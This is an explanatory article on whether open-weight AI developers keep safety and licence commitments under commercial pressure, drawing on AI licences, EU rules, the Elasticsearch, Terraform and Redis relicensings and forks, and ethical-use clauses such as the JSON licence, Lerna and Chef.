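# Do openly developed AI projects keep their safety commitments under commercial pressure?

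## The promises open AI projects make and the pressures on them

In an open AI project, developers publish an AI model, or the code or data behind it, for other people to download and build on. The developers include start-ups, groups of researchers and volunteers, and large companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. Many attach safety commitments to what they publish. These are public promises meant to limit harm, such as a licence that forbids covert surveillance or a company's pledge to test each new model before release.

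Most safety commitments are easy to make but become harder to keep when a customer's lawyers object to the licence, a rival offers a similar model without conditions, or money runs short. Open-source software companies faced this kind of pressure from 2018 onward, and several put later versions of their programs under stricter licences to protect their income (known as relicensing). AI projects have since faced it too.

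### What an open project publishes

A developer can publish a model's weights, code and data separately. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine its output. The code trains and runs the model. The data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the code and data are public.

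*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

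That definition belongs to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the standard meaning of "open source". The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrast AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and anyone can read and change those lines and reliably rebuild the running program from them. A model's weights come out of a training process that even the original developers find hard to repeat. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot check what went into it, including whether the developer kept its promise to leave out hazardous material.

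### Why a ban on harmful uses is not "open source"

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software has ten criteria. Under the sixth, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says this clause exists to prohibit "license traps that prevent open source from being used commercially", because the community wanted companies to join it. The first criterion, which bars royalties, is meant to remove the temptation to give up long-term gains for short-term ones.

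A licence that bans surveillance is not open source in this sense, even if the ban is worthy and the developer gives everything else away freely. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) kept the rule in its separate definition for AI, which requires that people be free to use an open-source AI system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". Volunteers who tried out the new definition thought that the research models BLOOM and StarCoder2 would probably pass if their legal terms changed. Both carry Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which allow free use and sharing but forbid listed uses. The OSI regards the responsible use of AI as a separate discussion, partly one for governments.

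The EU's AI Act spares developers of free and open-source general-purpose AI models some of the paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence must generally permit any use to qualify, but it may include proportionate terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It may not limit the model to non-commercial use or require users above a certain size to get a separate licence. A licence that bans surveillance might therefore meet the Commission's standard but not the OSI's. The scope of the exception for risky uses is unclear, because an earlier paragraph of the guidelines allows almost no restrictions on use.

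### Four kinds of commitment, and who could enforce them

Licence terms are the most visible kind of promise. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern the company's older Gemma models, are typical. They incorporate by reference a separate acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Google may terminate the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete every copy.

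Only the developer that granted the licence could sue over a breach, and its case would be shaky. Such licences normally rest on copyright, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, which makes it doubtful that there is anything to license. The developer could turn to contract law instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and models are passed on many times. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites a further objection, that the people who pass a model on have no duty to enforce the restrictions against those who receive it, and that the developer cannot sue those recipients itself.

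As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms. There were good test cases, because people were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered this, but under state law rather than any licence. An unenforced policy may still influence people who want to behave well.

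A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or ship it with a filter that screens inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards. The developer cannot stop this and usually cannot detect it. Most of the remaining control lies with the companies that distribute the weights or host the model for others, as Tse and colleagues observe, since those companies can keep a filter switched on and turn customers away. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more durable than safeguards added afterwards, though it is not a complete defence.

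Release discipline means testing a model or dataset before release, and delaying, limiting or withdrawing it if the tests go badly. In 2026, for example, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 first, then other users, and published the full weights last. Within a company, keeping such a promise depends on whoever has the authority to stop a launch, but a regulator can also enforce testing where the law provides for it. From August 2026 the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require their recall from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

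The AI company Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It sells access to closed models and competes with open developers, so readers have reason to treat its argument with some care, although the tests would apply to its own models too.

Governance rules determine who makes a project's decisions. They can take the form of a charter, board seats, votes for contributors, or a foundation, which is a nonprofit that holds a project's name, money or governance on behalf of its users and contributors. Board members and voting contributors can enforce these rules, and so can the owner of the project's trademark, by refusing the name to a version that breaks them. The rules bind the organisation but not outsiders who have already copied the model.

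### Two asymmetries

A developer can make a closed model open at any time but cannot reverse that decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can recall public weights, because people have copies on their own machines and can share them further. Even if the European Commission used its power to order a recall, it could at most end the official supply.

The other asymmetry is that a promise about one version of a model does not bind the next. A note at the top of Google's terms for older Gemma models refers Gemma 4 users to a different licence, Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows almost any use and requires little beyond keeping notices. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) lists changes both towards and away from openness. Meta went from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its K3 model under stricter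 terms than K2. Alibaba released a smaller version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under Apache 2.0 but kept commercial restrictions on the large one.

Together, the two asymmetries favour loose terms. When a developer drops a ban in a new version, users who dislike the ban move to that version, but when it adds one, they can stay with the old version, which nobody can take away from them. A new restriction therefore has force only to the extent that the new model's improvements make the restriction worth accepting.

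### Where the commercial pressure comes from

The most obvious pressure on open developers is their own need for revenue. Many earn money by running their models for paying customers, but once the weights are public, a cloud company can sell the same service. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article, describes how open developers have responded by limiting who can use their models for free. Moonshot's K3 licence requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Businesses that use K3 internally are exempt. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model, then replaced the ban with a $20 million threshold for M3.

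These conditions protect income but do nothing to prevent harm, since a small company below the threshold owes nothing, however it uses the model. A licence can become much stricter without adding any safety commitments, and it is easy to mistake commercial restrictions for safety restrictions.

Revenue also shapes what companies say about openness in general. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia, which sells chips and gains from every new model that needs them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control.

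Open developers also face competition from rivals with looser terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. It found permissive licences on 61.4% of the models and an acceptable use policy on only 21.2%. A developer that adds conditions is therefore competing with a majority that has none. Some of those competitors found other ways to earn money. According to Huxiu, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under the permissive MIT licence and raised its own peak-hour prices by 350%.

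A customer's lawyers can object to a licence restriction even if the customer does not intend to break it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences with such restrictions, named adoption as perhaps the greatest difficulty, because a company's lawyers would have to examine every restriction before its engineers could use the software. Lawyers already know the MIT and Apache licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), which announced the change to Apache 2.0, promises developers that they will have "well-understood terms" and will no longer need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

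Hosts and payment companies can push the opposite way. A site that distributes models can take one down, and a payment company can refuse to process payments for a site whose content it considers risky. Either may force a project to adopt limits its developers never wanted or enforce limits they had ignored.

Donors and employers can influence an open project without changing its licence or charter. The project's maintainers, who review and accept changes to it, often draw their salaries from a company that uses the project. That company can move them to other work, and a donor can decline to renew a grant.

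### Four tests for a commitment

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a software licence and a foundation's charter:

1. Is the commitment still in the current version?
2. Does it reach downstream versions, meaning the adapted models and applications that other people build from the original?
3. Does anyone act on a breach?
4. Did the developer keep the commitment when keeping it cost something?

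The first question is the easiest to answer, usually by reading the latest licence, release notes or charter. The second requires checking what other people have published. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on an original model do not reliably survive when someone uploads a modified copy, so a flow-down clause is weak evidence. For the third, lawsuits, cancelled accounts and models taken down by a host all count. The fourth distinguishes promises that were kept under pressure from those that nobody ever had a reason to break. The latter should be recorded as "untested" rather than as a pass or a failure.

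Larkspur, an invented company, publishes a speech-recognition model under a licence that forbids covert surveillance and has a flow-down clause, which requires adapted versions to carry the same ban. Three years later, Larkspur's newest model has the same licence, so the commitment passes the first test. By then, other people have published forty adapted versions, but twenty-six of them come with an MIT licence and no mention of surveillance, so in practice the ban reaches only fourteen. A journalist then reports that a landlord is using one of the adapted models to listen to tenants. Larkspur complains to the hosting site, which removes that model, but the landlord keeps using the copy already on the office computer.

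In the same year, a security firm offers Larkspur a third of its annual income for a private licence without the ban, and Larkspur signs. The commitment has now failed the fourth test, but a reader who checked only the current public licence would not know, because its wording has not changed since the first day.

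## How Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis changed their licences

Between 2021 and 2024, three software companies put stricter licences on programs that many other businesses depended on. The programs were Elastic's Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data; HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from written instructions; and the company Redis's database, also called Redis, which holds data in memory so that applications can reach it quickly.

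These companies had promised openness rather than safety, but their cases are relevant to safety commitments because each company withdrew a public promise when it wanted more revenue. Each time, outsiders created a fork, which means they continued developing the last open version independently.

The database company MongoDB had set the precedent in October 2018, when it moved its database to a licence it had written, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone may use and modify a program under the SSPL, but a company that offers the program as an online service must publish the source code of the whole service, including its tools for monitoring, backup and storage. This deters cloud companies such as Amazon, which sell access to other people's programs. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not recognise the SSPL as open source.

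### Elasticsearch, 2021

Elasticsearch had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence until early 2021. From version 7.11, users had to choose between the SSPL and the company's own Elastic License, neither of which meets the OSI's definition of open source. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* said the change was a response to cloud companies, and named Amazon's Elasticsearch service as one that profited from the program "without contributing back". The company expected little disruption because over 90% of new downloads were already under the Elastic License. Elastic's *License change clarification* later conceded that the SSPL "is not considered open source".

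In April 2021, Amazon launched OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch 7.10.2, so that it could keep selling the service to its cloud customers. Version 7.10.2 was still under Apache 2.0, and OpenSearch used the same licence. Amazon owned the fork alone until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects for many companies.

### Terraform, 2023

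On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp moved future releases of Terraform and its other products from the Mozilla Public License (MPL), an open-source licence, to the Business Source License (BSL). It complained about vendors who used open-source work for their own commercial goals "without providing material contributions back", while it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open products. Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL, an era of open-source software might be ending* pointed out that less than two years earlier the founders had praised the role of open source in the prospectus for the company's stock market listing.

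HashiCorp's *Business Source License* lets people copy, modify and use Terraform, even commercially, unless they are competing with HashiCorp. It defines a competing product as a paid one that "significantly overlaps" with HashiCorp's own paid versions. Each release returns to the Mozilla Public License four years after publication, so the first restricted versions of Terraform should become open source in 2027.

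Many users found the definition of competition too vague to rely on. In a manifesto quoted by Willison (2023), a group of them warned that every company using Terraform now had to wonder whether its work might count as competitive. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed it. HashiCorp did not reverse its decision, and on 25 August the group announced a fork, which became OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, whose products help customers run Terraform, did most of the work.

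### Redis, 2024

Redis made the most explicit promise of the three companies. In 2018, after it put stricter terms on some add-on modules, it assured users that the main program was under the permissive BSD licence and "will always remain BSD", according to RedMonk. On 20 March 2024 the company announced that version 7.4 and all later versions would be released under the user's choice of the SSPL or the Redis Source Available License, which forbids selling the program or offering it as a managed service.

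Redis (2024) said that it sponsored most of the software's development, while the largest cloud companies handled most commercial sales. Under the new terms, those companies would need to sign an agreement with Redis to offer the new version. The company admitted that the software was no longer open source by the OSI's definition.

Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 under the old BSD licence. Long-time Redis contributors led it, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, had already said that he "wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsors a fork", according to FOSS Force.

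### How one company can change everyone's terms

People who write code for an open project, or their employers, normally keep the copyright in it. To publish that code under a new licence, a company needs permission from every contributor, and a large project may have hundreds. Many companies therefore ask contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the company broad rights over whatever they submit. Some agreements transfer the copyright itself.

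Elasticsearch had 1,573 contributors, according to the software engineer Drew DeVault, quoted by InfoQ (2021). They kept their copyright but had granted Elastic a licence to distribute their work without restriction, so Elastic could change the licence without asking them again. A speaker quoted by LWN, a news site for open-source developers, called such arrangements an "asymmetry" because everyone has the freedoms in the public licence, but only one company can also release the code on proprietary terms.

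A project with a permissive licence can move to stricter terms without a contributor agreement. The BSD licence lets anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms, as long as the copyright notices stay in place. Redis could rely on this for its old code, and began requiring a contributor agreement for new contributions only when it changed the licence. Amazon could also have made a proprietary version of the old code, but it couldn't have called it Redis, because the Redis company owned the trademark.

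A company that changes its licence cannot take back the versions it has already published, and this is the legal basis of every fork. Redis told users that its change was "not retroactive" and that they could keep using earlier versions under the BSD licence indefinitely.

The right to an old version loses value as the program ages, though, because someone has to find and fix its security flaws. HashiCorp told competitors that they could not use its future bug fixes or security patches. Redis promised critical patches for its old versions only until it released version 9.0 of its free edition. People who depend on an open version therefore need someone else to maintain it, and whether they can find anyone depends largely on who did that work before the licence changed.

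### Who did the work before and after

Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, measured this for all three programs and their forks by counting commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and the lines each commit added or deleted. Foster identified contributors' employers from their GitHub profiles and email addresses or, when those weren't enough, by searching LinkedIn and asking people in the projects. To leave out occasional contributors, the table counts only people with at least ten commits for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the others.

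| Original project | Regular contributors in the year before the change | Regular contributors after the change | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 67 from Elastic, 3 others | 65 from Elastic, 2 others (first year) | OpenSearch: 7 from Amazon, 2 others (first year) |
| Terraform | 21 from HashiCorp, 2 others | 24 from HashiCorp, 2 others (first year) | OpenTofu: 31 people at 11 organisations (first year) |
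| Redis | 6 from Redis, 12 others | 7 from Redis, no others (first six months) | Valkey: 29 people at 10 companies (first six months) |

Elastic and HashiCorp had hardly any outside contributors to lose. Elastic's employees wrote about 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch in both the year before the licence change and the year after. HashiCorp's Terraform had two regular outside contributors, who had together added 84 lines in a year.

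At Redis, by contrast, twelve regular outside contributors had made 54% of the commits in the year before the change, against 28% for the six employees. The employees had added far more lines, but Foster attributes much of that to a few very large changes. Within weeks of the new licence, all twelve outsiders had stopped or reduced their contributions. Eighteen of the first 29 regular contributors to Valkey, the Redis fork, had worked on Redis, whereas none of the first 31 at OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the program from scratch.

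A fork can also end up under the control of one company. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees made 80% of the additions and 91% of the deletions. By the last year of Amazon's ownership, the share of additions made by Amazon's regular contributors had fallen to 63%, and one person at the software company Aiven made most of the additions by regular contributors outside Amazon. OpenTofu and Valkey, which started under a foundation, had contributors from a wider range of employers from the beginning, although Spacelift accounted for 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu.

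These shares depend heavily on the unit of measurement. The seven Amazon employees who wrote most of OpenSearch's new lines made only 34% of its commits. In Valkey's first six months, Google appears to have written 41% of the added lines, but most of those came from two formatting changes. The counts of people and employers are more reliable than the percentages, but neither covers work such as planning or helping users.

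*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026), a later study, looked at projects that one company already dominated. It compared contributors in the year before and the year after relicensing at MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana (Elastic's program for displaying search data) and Schema Registry (Confluent's data-management tool). Activity was mostly stable or slightly down, and the most active outsiders did not leave en masse, though some became less active. The paper suggests that relicensing may stall a community's growth. These findings are compatible with the exodus at Redis, because outsiders had been doing a large share of the work there and could move to Valkey within days.

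Lasting forks are rare. Foster counted about eighteen programs that companies had moved from open-source to other licences since 2018, but found lasting forks of only five, all relicensed by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. MongoDB's change, which began the trend, produced none. A company that relicenses a program therefore faces a real risk of a fork only if somebody has a strong reason to continue the old version and the money to do it. In all three companies' cases, those who continued the old version included businesses with a product to protect.

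### Whether the stricter licences paid

RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the four companies that had changed their licences and had public accounts. Their revenue kept rising afterwards, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value grew enormously, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

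These figures are weak evidence that relicensing was pointless. The sample is tiny, Confluent changed its terms before it had to publish accounts, and nobody can know how the companies would have done under the old licences. If a stricter licence prevented a slump, the figures would look the same as if it had no effect. They do rule out a large and obvious gain across the group, which a company might hope for when it gives up the goodwill of being open source.

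Some companies found ways to earn more from an open project without changing its licence. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes how Buoyant, the company behind the networking program Linkerd, limited the ready-made stable releases to its customers in February 2024 but kept the source code open. By October, Buoyant reported that it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable, and it spent some of the money on more maintainers. Linkerd already belonged to a neutral foundation, but all its maintainers worked for Buoyant, so the foundation's ownership did little to restrain the company.

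Perforce, the owner of the server-management program Puppet, kept the Apache licence too, but let the public code fall several releases behind its commercial version. Users started a fork, OpenVox, in January 2025.

### Partial returns to open source

In August 2024 Elastic added a third licence option, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which the OSI recognises. The AGPL requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. Unlike the SSPL, it does not cover the rest of the service, but its requirements are much stricter than those of Apache 2.0, so Elastic did not return to its original terms.

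Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. He wrote that Elastic had expected a fork and had wanted to end market confusion between its product and Amazon's. By 2024 Amazon was "fully invested in their fork" and the two companies were on good terms again.

Redis did the same on 1 May 2025, when it also offered version 8 under the AGPL. Trollope (2025) wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the stricter licence had achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company in November 2024, helped bring about the change. LWN quotes him saying that he "truly wanted" his new code for Redis to be open source.

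Elastic and Redis both have an interest in presenting an awkward reversal as the end of a successful plan. But if their accounts are even partly true, forking was a weaker check on them than it appears. Both wanted Amazon to stop selling their programs under terms that earned them nothing, and a fork was one way for that to happen. Redis seems to have regretted losing its contributors and their goodwill, and the AGPL has not brought back the old terms. HashiCorp has made no similar return with Terraform, and Foster and Germonprez list none in their September 2026 account.

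Redis's 2018 promise is specific enough to judge by the four tests. The company stopped releasing new versions of Redis under the BSD licence when keeping it was costing money. The promise lasted better downstream, because Valkey still distributes the old code and its own additions under BSD. People responded to the breach by leaving Redis rather than going to court.

### The forks in 2026

Most forks fade soon after they start, and RedMonk says a main reason is that they don't attract enough participants quickly. Valkey has avoided this. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in nearly every month since the fork, with more companies taking part. Amazon employed 30 of the contributors whose employer RedMonk could identify, while Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google each employed at least three.

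AWS claims that Valkey has had nearly twice as many active contributors and accepted changes as Redis. RedMonk found a smaller gap in active contributors, usually in single digits. RedMonk's figure is safer to use because AWS sells a Valkey service, although RedMonk's own customers include Amazon and Google. Neither comparison measures how many people use the two programs.

Valkey released version 9.1 in May 2026, with work from more than eighty contributors, according to the Linux Foundation's *Valkey Enhances Efficiency, Security, and Modular Performance with 9.1 Release* (2026).

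OpenSearch has been under the Linux Foundation since 2024, and OpenTofu moved in April 2025 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) uses GitHub activity as a rough proxy for usage. This activity suggests that people still use both the originals and the forks, but that some users switched, more of them to OpenTofu and Valkey than to OpenSearch.

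### What carries over to AI models

The new licences restricted almost no one except competitors. Under HashiCorp's terms, a company could use Terraform to run the servers for a covert surveillance system, as long as it did not sell a product that competed with HashiCorp's. The revenue thresholds that Moonshot and MiniMax put on their AI models work in much the same way. A Redis spokesperson cited Meta's licence for its Llama models as a parallel in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*. The software cases are therefore good evidence that open AI developers will add commercial conditions when other companies resell their work. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer will keep a safety restriction that drives customers away, because none of these companies had such a restriction.

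The three forks defended the freedom to use a program, including to make money from it. None of them formed to defend a safety rule. Foster quotes the software researcher David Wheeler's list of the usual reasons for forks. It includes slow decisions, closed governance, unwelcome licences and disputes over technical direction, but not protecting outsiders from misuse.

A fork is badly suited to enforcing a safety commitment. If Larkspur, the invented speech-recognition company, dropped its surveillance ban in its next model, volunteers could continue the old model with the ban intact, but a firm that wanted to listen to tenants would download the new one. OpenTofu and Valkey could attract users because they offered more freedom than the originals, whereas a fork that kept the ban would offer less. The tenants whom the ban protects are neither customers nor contributors, so they cannot pressure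 Larkspur by leaving.

A company can even use a fork to avoid safety rules. If Larkspur had released its first model under an MIT licence and added the ban later, the surveillance firm could pay for a fork of the first model, as Amazon paid for OpenSearch when Elastic tightened its terms.

Large models are also harder to fork than programs. OpenTofu's developers could improve their fork of Terraform by editing its code, but to improve a forked model, developers have to pay for further training, which takes computing power, suitable data and expertise.

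Small adaptations of a model are cheap, and people often publish them. It is harder for a fork to keep up with a developer that trains a new generation of models, and the fork usually cannot repeat the original training because few developers publish all their data. Foster's condition for a lasting fork, that it have enough "support and resources", is much harder to meet when each new version needs its own training run. Amazon and Google could afford one, but both have their own models to sell.

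An AI developer also risks less from losing contributors. Redis lost outside contributors who had been making more than half of its commits. A company that trains a model with its own staff has no outside contributors to lose, so it resembles HashiCorp in this respect. It needs no contributor agreement to release its next model under different terms.

Users of open-weight models can also respond by switching to a rival's model, which for many applications is easier than replacing a database. That possibility may restrain a developer that wants to add fees or commercial conditions. But it does nothing to preserve a ban on harmful uses, because the customers with a reason to switch are the ones who object to the ban.

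## How Lerna, Chef and the JSON licence tried to forbid harmful uses

Before AI developers wrote bans on harmful uses into their licences, a few programmers had tried it with ordinary software. An early example was SPICE, a circuit simulator from the University of California at Berkeley, whose licence barred the South African police from using it. When the programmer Bruce Perens came across the licence in the 1990s, it still contained the ban, although apartheid had ended and the police had never needed a circuit simulator.

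Perens recalls in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* (2019) that the failure of this ethical clause prompted him to write rules against discriminating by person, group or field of use. He wrote them for Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, and they later became part of the Open Source Definition.

### "Good, not Evil"

In late 2002 Douglas Crockford put up a web page describing JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, along with Java code for reading and writing it. He released the code under the permissive MIT licence but added a sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The condition applied only to his code, not the format, so anyone could avoid it by writing their own code to handle JSON.

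Crockford treated the sentence as something of a joke. In his 2011 talk *The JSON Saga*, he said he wrote it when the War on Terror had just begun and he wanted to do his part against the "evil-doers". About once a year, a lawyer from IBM asked him for an exemption because the company did not expect to do evil itself but could not speak for its customers. Crockford gave "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, his JavaScript code checker, for evil.

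Organisations that distribute other people's software could not treat the clause as a joke, because they pass the licence terms on to everyone who uses their collections. On a Debian mailing list, Niels (2012) objected that the clause broke Debian's guidelines and that nobody had defined "evil", so users could hardly tell whether they were complying. Tagliamonte (2012) quotes a maintainer who expected to have to move Transmission, a popular file-sharing program, into Debian's non-free section because it relied too heavily on an affected library.

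The clause also covered the JSON code in PHP, a programming language for websites, so many Linux distributions left out PHP's JSON support. In early 2015 PHP's developers voted 32 to 0 to replace the code. The licence was one reason, but in the proposal, *PHP RFC* (2015), Zelenka also complained that the old code was slow and had no maintainer.

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, allowed its projects to use Crockford's Java library until 3 November 2016, when it added the JSON licence to its list of forbidden licences. In its *ASF 3rd Party License Policy*, the foundation objects to subjective restrictions on use "with no definition of the arbiter" and says it does not want to surprise people who build on its software. Within two weeks, Gates (2016) reported in *A grace period for getting rid of JSON license jars* that the ban was preventing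 new releases of Hadoop, Hive and Spark, three programs for processing large amounts of data.

The foundation's head of legal affairs then gave existing users until 30 April 2017 to remove the library. In the announcement, *JSON License and Apache Projects* (2016), Jagielski acknowledged no real "outcry" from users about the licence. The foundation was applying a general rule about licences, and nobody had accused anyone of using the library for evil.

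Crockford eventually gave up the clause. The Java library has been in the public domain since the release of 24 September 2022, which means he claims no rights over it. Some users asked for a standard licence because the law in countries such as Japan does not define the public domain. In the discussion *License change request*, Crockford told them not to use the library if the public domain was not "liberal enough".

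But the old terms stayed in use. Roque (2023), in *JSON license*, found that 67 add-ons for Jenkins, a tool that automates building and testing software, still depended directly on versions under the JSON licence.

The JSON clause reached downstream users because the licence required every copy to include it. But it deterred careful lawyers and volunteers who had no plans to do evil. Anyone who did plan to do evil could ignore it, and Crockford showed no interest in pursuing anyone.

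### Lerna's ban on immigration contractors

Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, also used the MIT licence. On 28 August 2018 one of its developers, Jamie Kyle, proposed denying that licence to a list of organisations because they worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The list had sixteen names, including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Johns Hopkins University, according to Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*. Kyle felt helpless about what ICE was doing and, in a post quoted by Packt Hub, called open source the "one thing I have control over".

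Lerna's other lead developers agreed at first. But by 30 August, Daniel Stockman, the only active core contributor over the previous year, had restored the MIT licence and removed Kyle from the project. In an apology reproduced in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, Stockman called the clause unenforceable and his support for it "rash". He said its impact had been "almost 100% negative" and that it had made no real progress towards its goal.

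Stockman still wanted ICE abolished, but he told Vice that a licence change would neither achieve that nor hurt the agency's contractors. He also thought that a few core contributors should not agree among themselves to change the legal terms of a community project. Meeker noted in *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens* (2018) that at least one contributor had protested by asking Lerna to remove all his code.

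Kyle suspected that Microsoft had caused his removal. Stockman confirmed discussing the matter with a Microsoft employee who also worked on another open-source project. He denied that the conversation was the reason for the removal, and cited Kyle's past breaches of Lerna's code of conduct. There is little sign of commercial pressure beyond that conversation. The loudest objections came from open-source developers such as Eric Raymond, a founder of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), who wanted people to shun the project.

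Anyone could check whether an organisation was on Lerna's list, so vagueness was not the problem. The clause failed partly because the listed organisations had little to lose. The law blog TechnoLlama reported that most experts thought the change could affect only new versions, and noted that anyone could avoid it by forking the project.

### Code withdrawn from Chef

A year later, another developer pressured an ICE contractor without changing any licence. Chef, a Seattle company, made software that sets up and manages servers. In September 2019 the tech writer Shanley Kane drew attention to its $100,000 contract with ICE, according to Built In's *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written several add-ons that Chef's customers relied on.

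On 19 September Vargo removed his add-ons from RubyGems, the public site from which customers' systems downloaded them. In a notice on the page for one add-on, *Chef Sugar*, he wrote that he had an obligation to keep his code from "being used for evil". He apologised to users for the disruption and offered to restore everything if Chef cancelled the contract.

Chef first tried to get the code back. In its timeline, Chef (2019) recorded the first failures at about 7:30 that morning. By 10:47 its engineers were publishing replacement copies under new names, and in the rush they briefly listed the company instead of Vargo as the author of one. Chef then sent RubyGems a signed agreement showing that it owned the code Vargo had written as an employee. RubyGems accepted this, and the originals were back before noon the next day.

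Chef's chief executive also defended the contract on the day of the outage. In *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*, Crist (2019) told employees that working with the government was a "principled decision" and had nothing to do with the contract's value. He considered it wrong to separate migrant families and detain children, but he did not think it appropriate or practical for Chef to choose which government agencies to work with.

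Four days later Crist gave in. In a message to employees that Chef published on 23 September, he said the company would not renew its contracts with ICE and with Customs and Border Protection when they expired over the following year. Chef would complete the work it had already agreed to, donate an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from both contracts to charities helping affected families, and write an ethics policy to judge future contracts.

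Vargo's protest changed a company's position within days, which Lerna's clause had not done. But the outage cannot fully explain the change, because Chef's service had been back to normal for three days when Crist changed his mind, and RubyGems had already taken the withdrawn code out of Vargo's control. Crist thanked employees who had argued for a change over the past year, and GeekWire linked the dispute to a wider activist campaign against technology contracts with ICE. The outage probably mattered most because it made a small contract a problem that customers and staff could no longer overlook.

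Chef was also an easier target than the organisations on Lerna's list, because it was a single company with a small contract at stake and many of its employees already agreed with the protester.

Vargo's method would work less well with an open-weight model. Removing the add-ons caused failures because customers' systems downloaded them during operation, whereas a company can run a model from a saved copy.

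Chef promised only to let two contracts expire, which did not commit a new owner to refuse similar ones. In September 2020 the software company Progress agreed to buy Chef for $220 million, according to WilmerHale (2020), the law firm that advised it.

### The Hippocratic License and Ethical Source

In the same month as the Chef protest, the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic License. It added a sentence to the MIT licence forbidding activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. Built In reports that Ehmke identified with Vargo's protest. MongoDB's licence change in 2018 had already suggested to her that software creators were "disempowered" over how others used their work.

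The OSI quickly declared that the licence was not open source. In a post quoted by It's FOSS, Ehmke replied that this was a fault in open source itself, which prevented developers from "protecting our labor" from use by organisations like ICE. Brasseur (2019), a supporter of the OSI's definition, sympathised with the clause and was happy for people to use it, as long as they called the licence proprietary.

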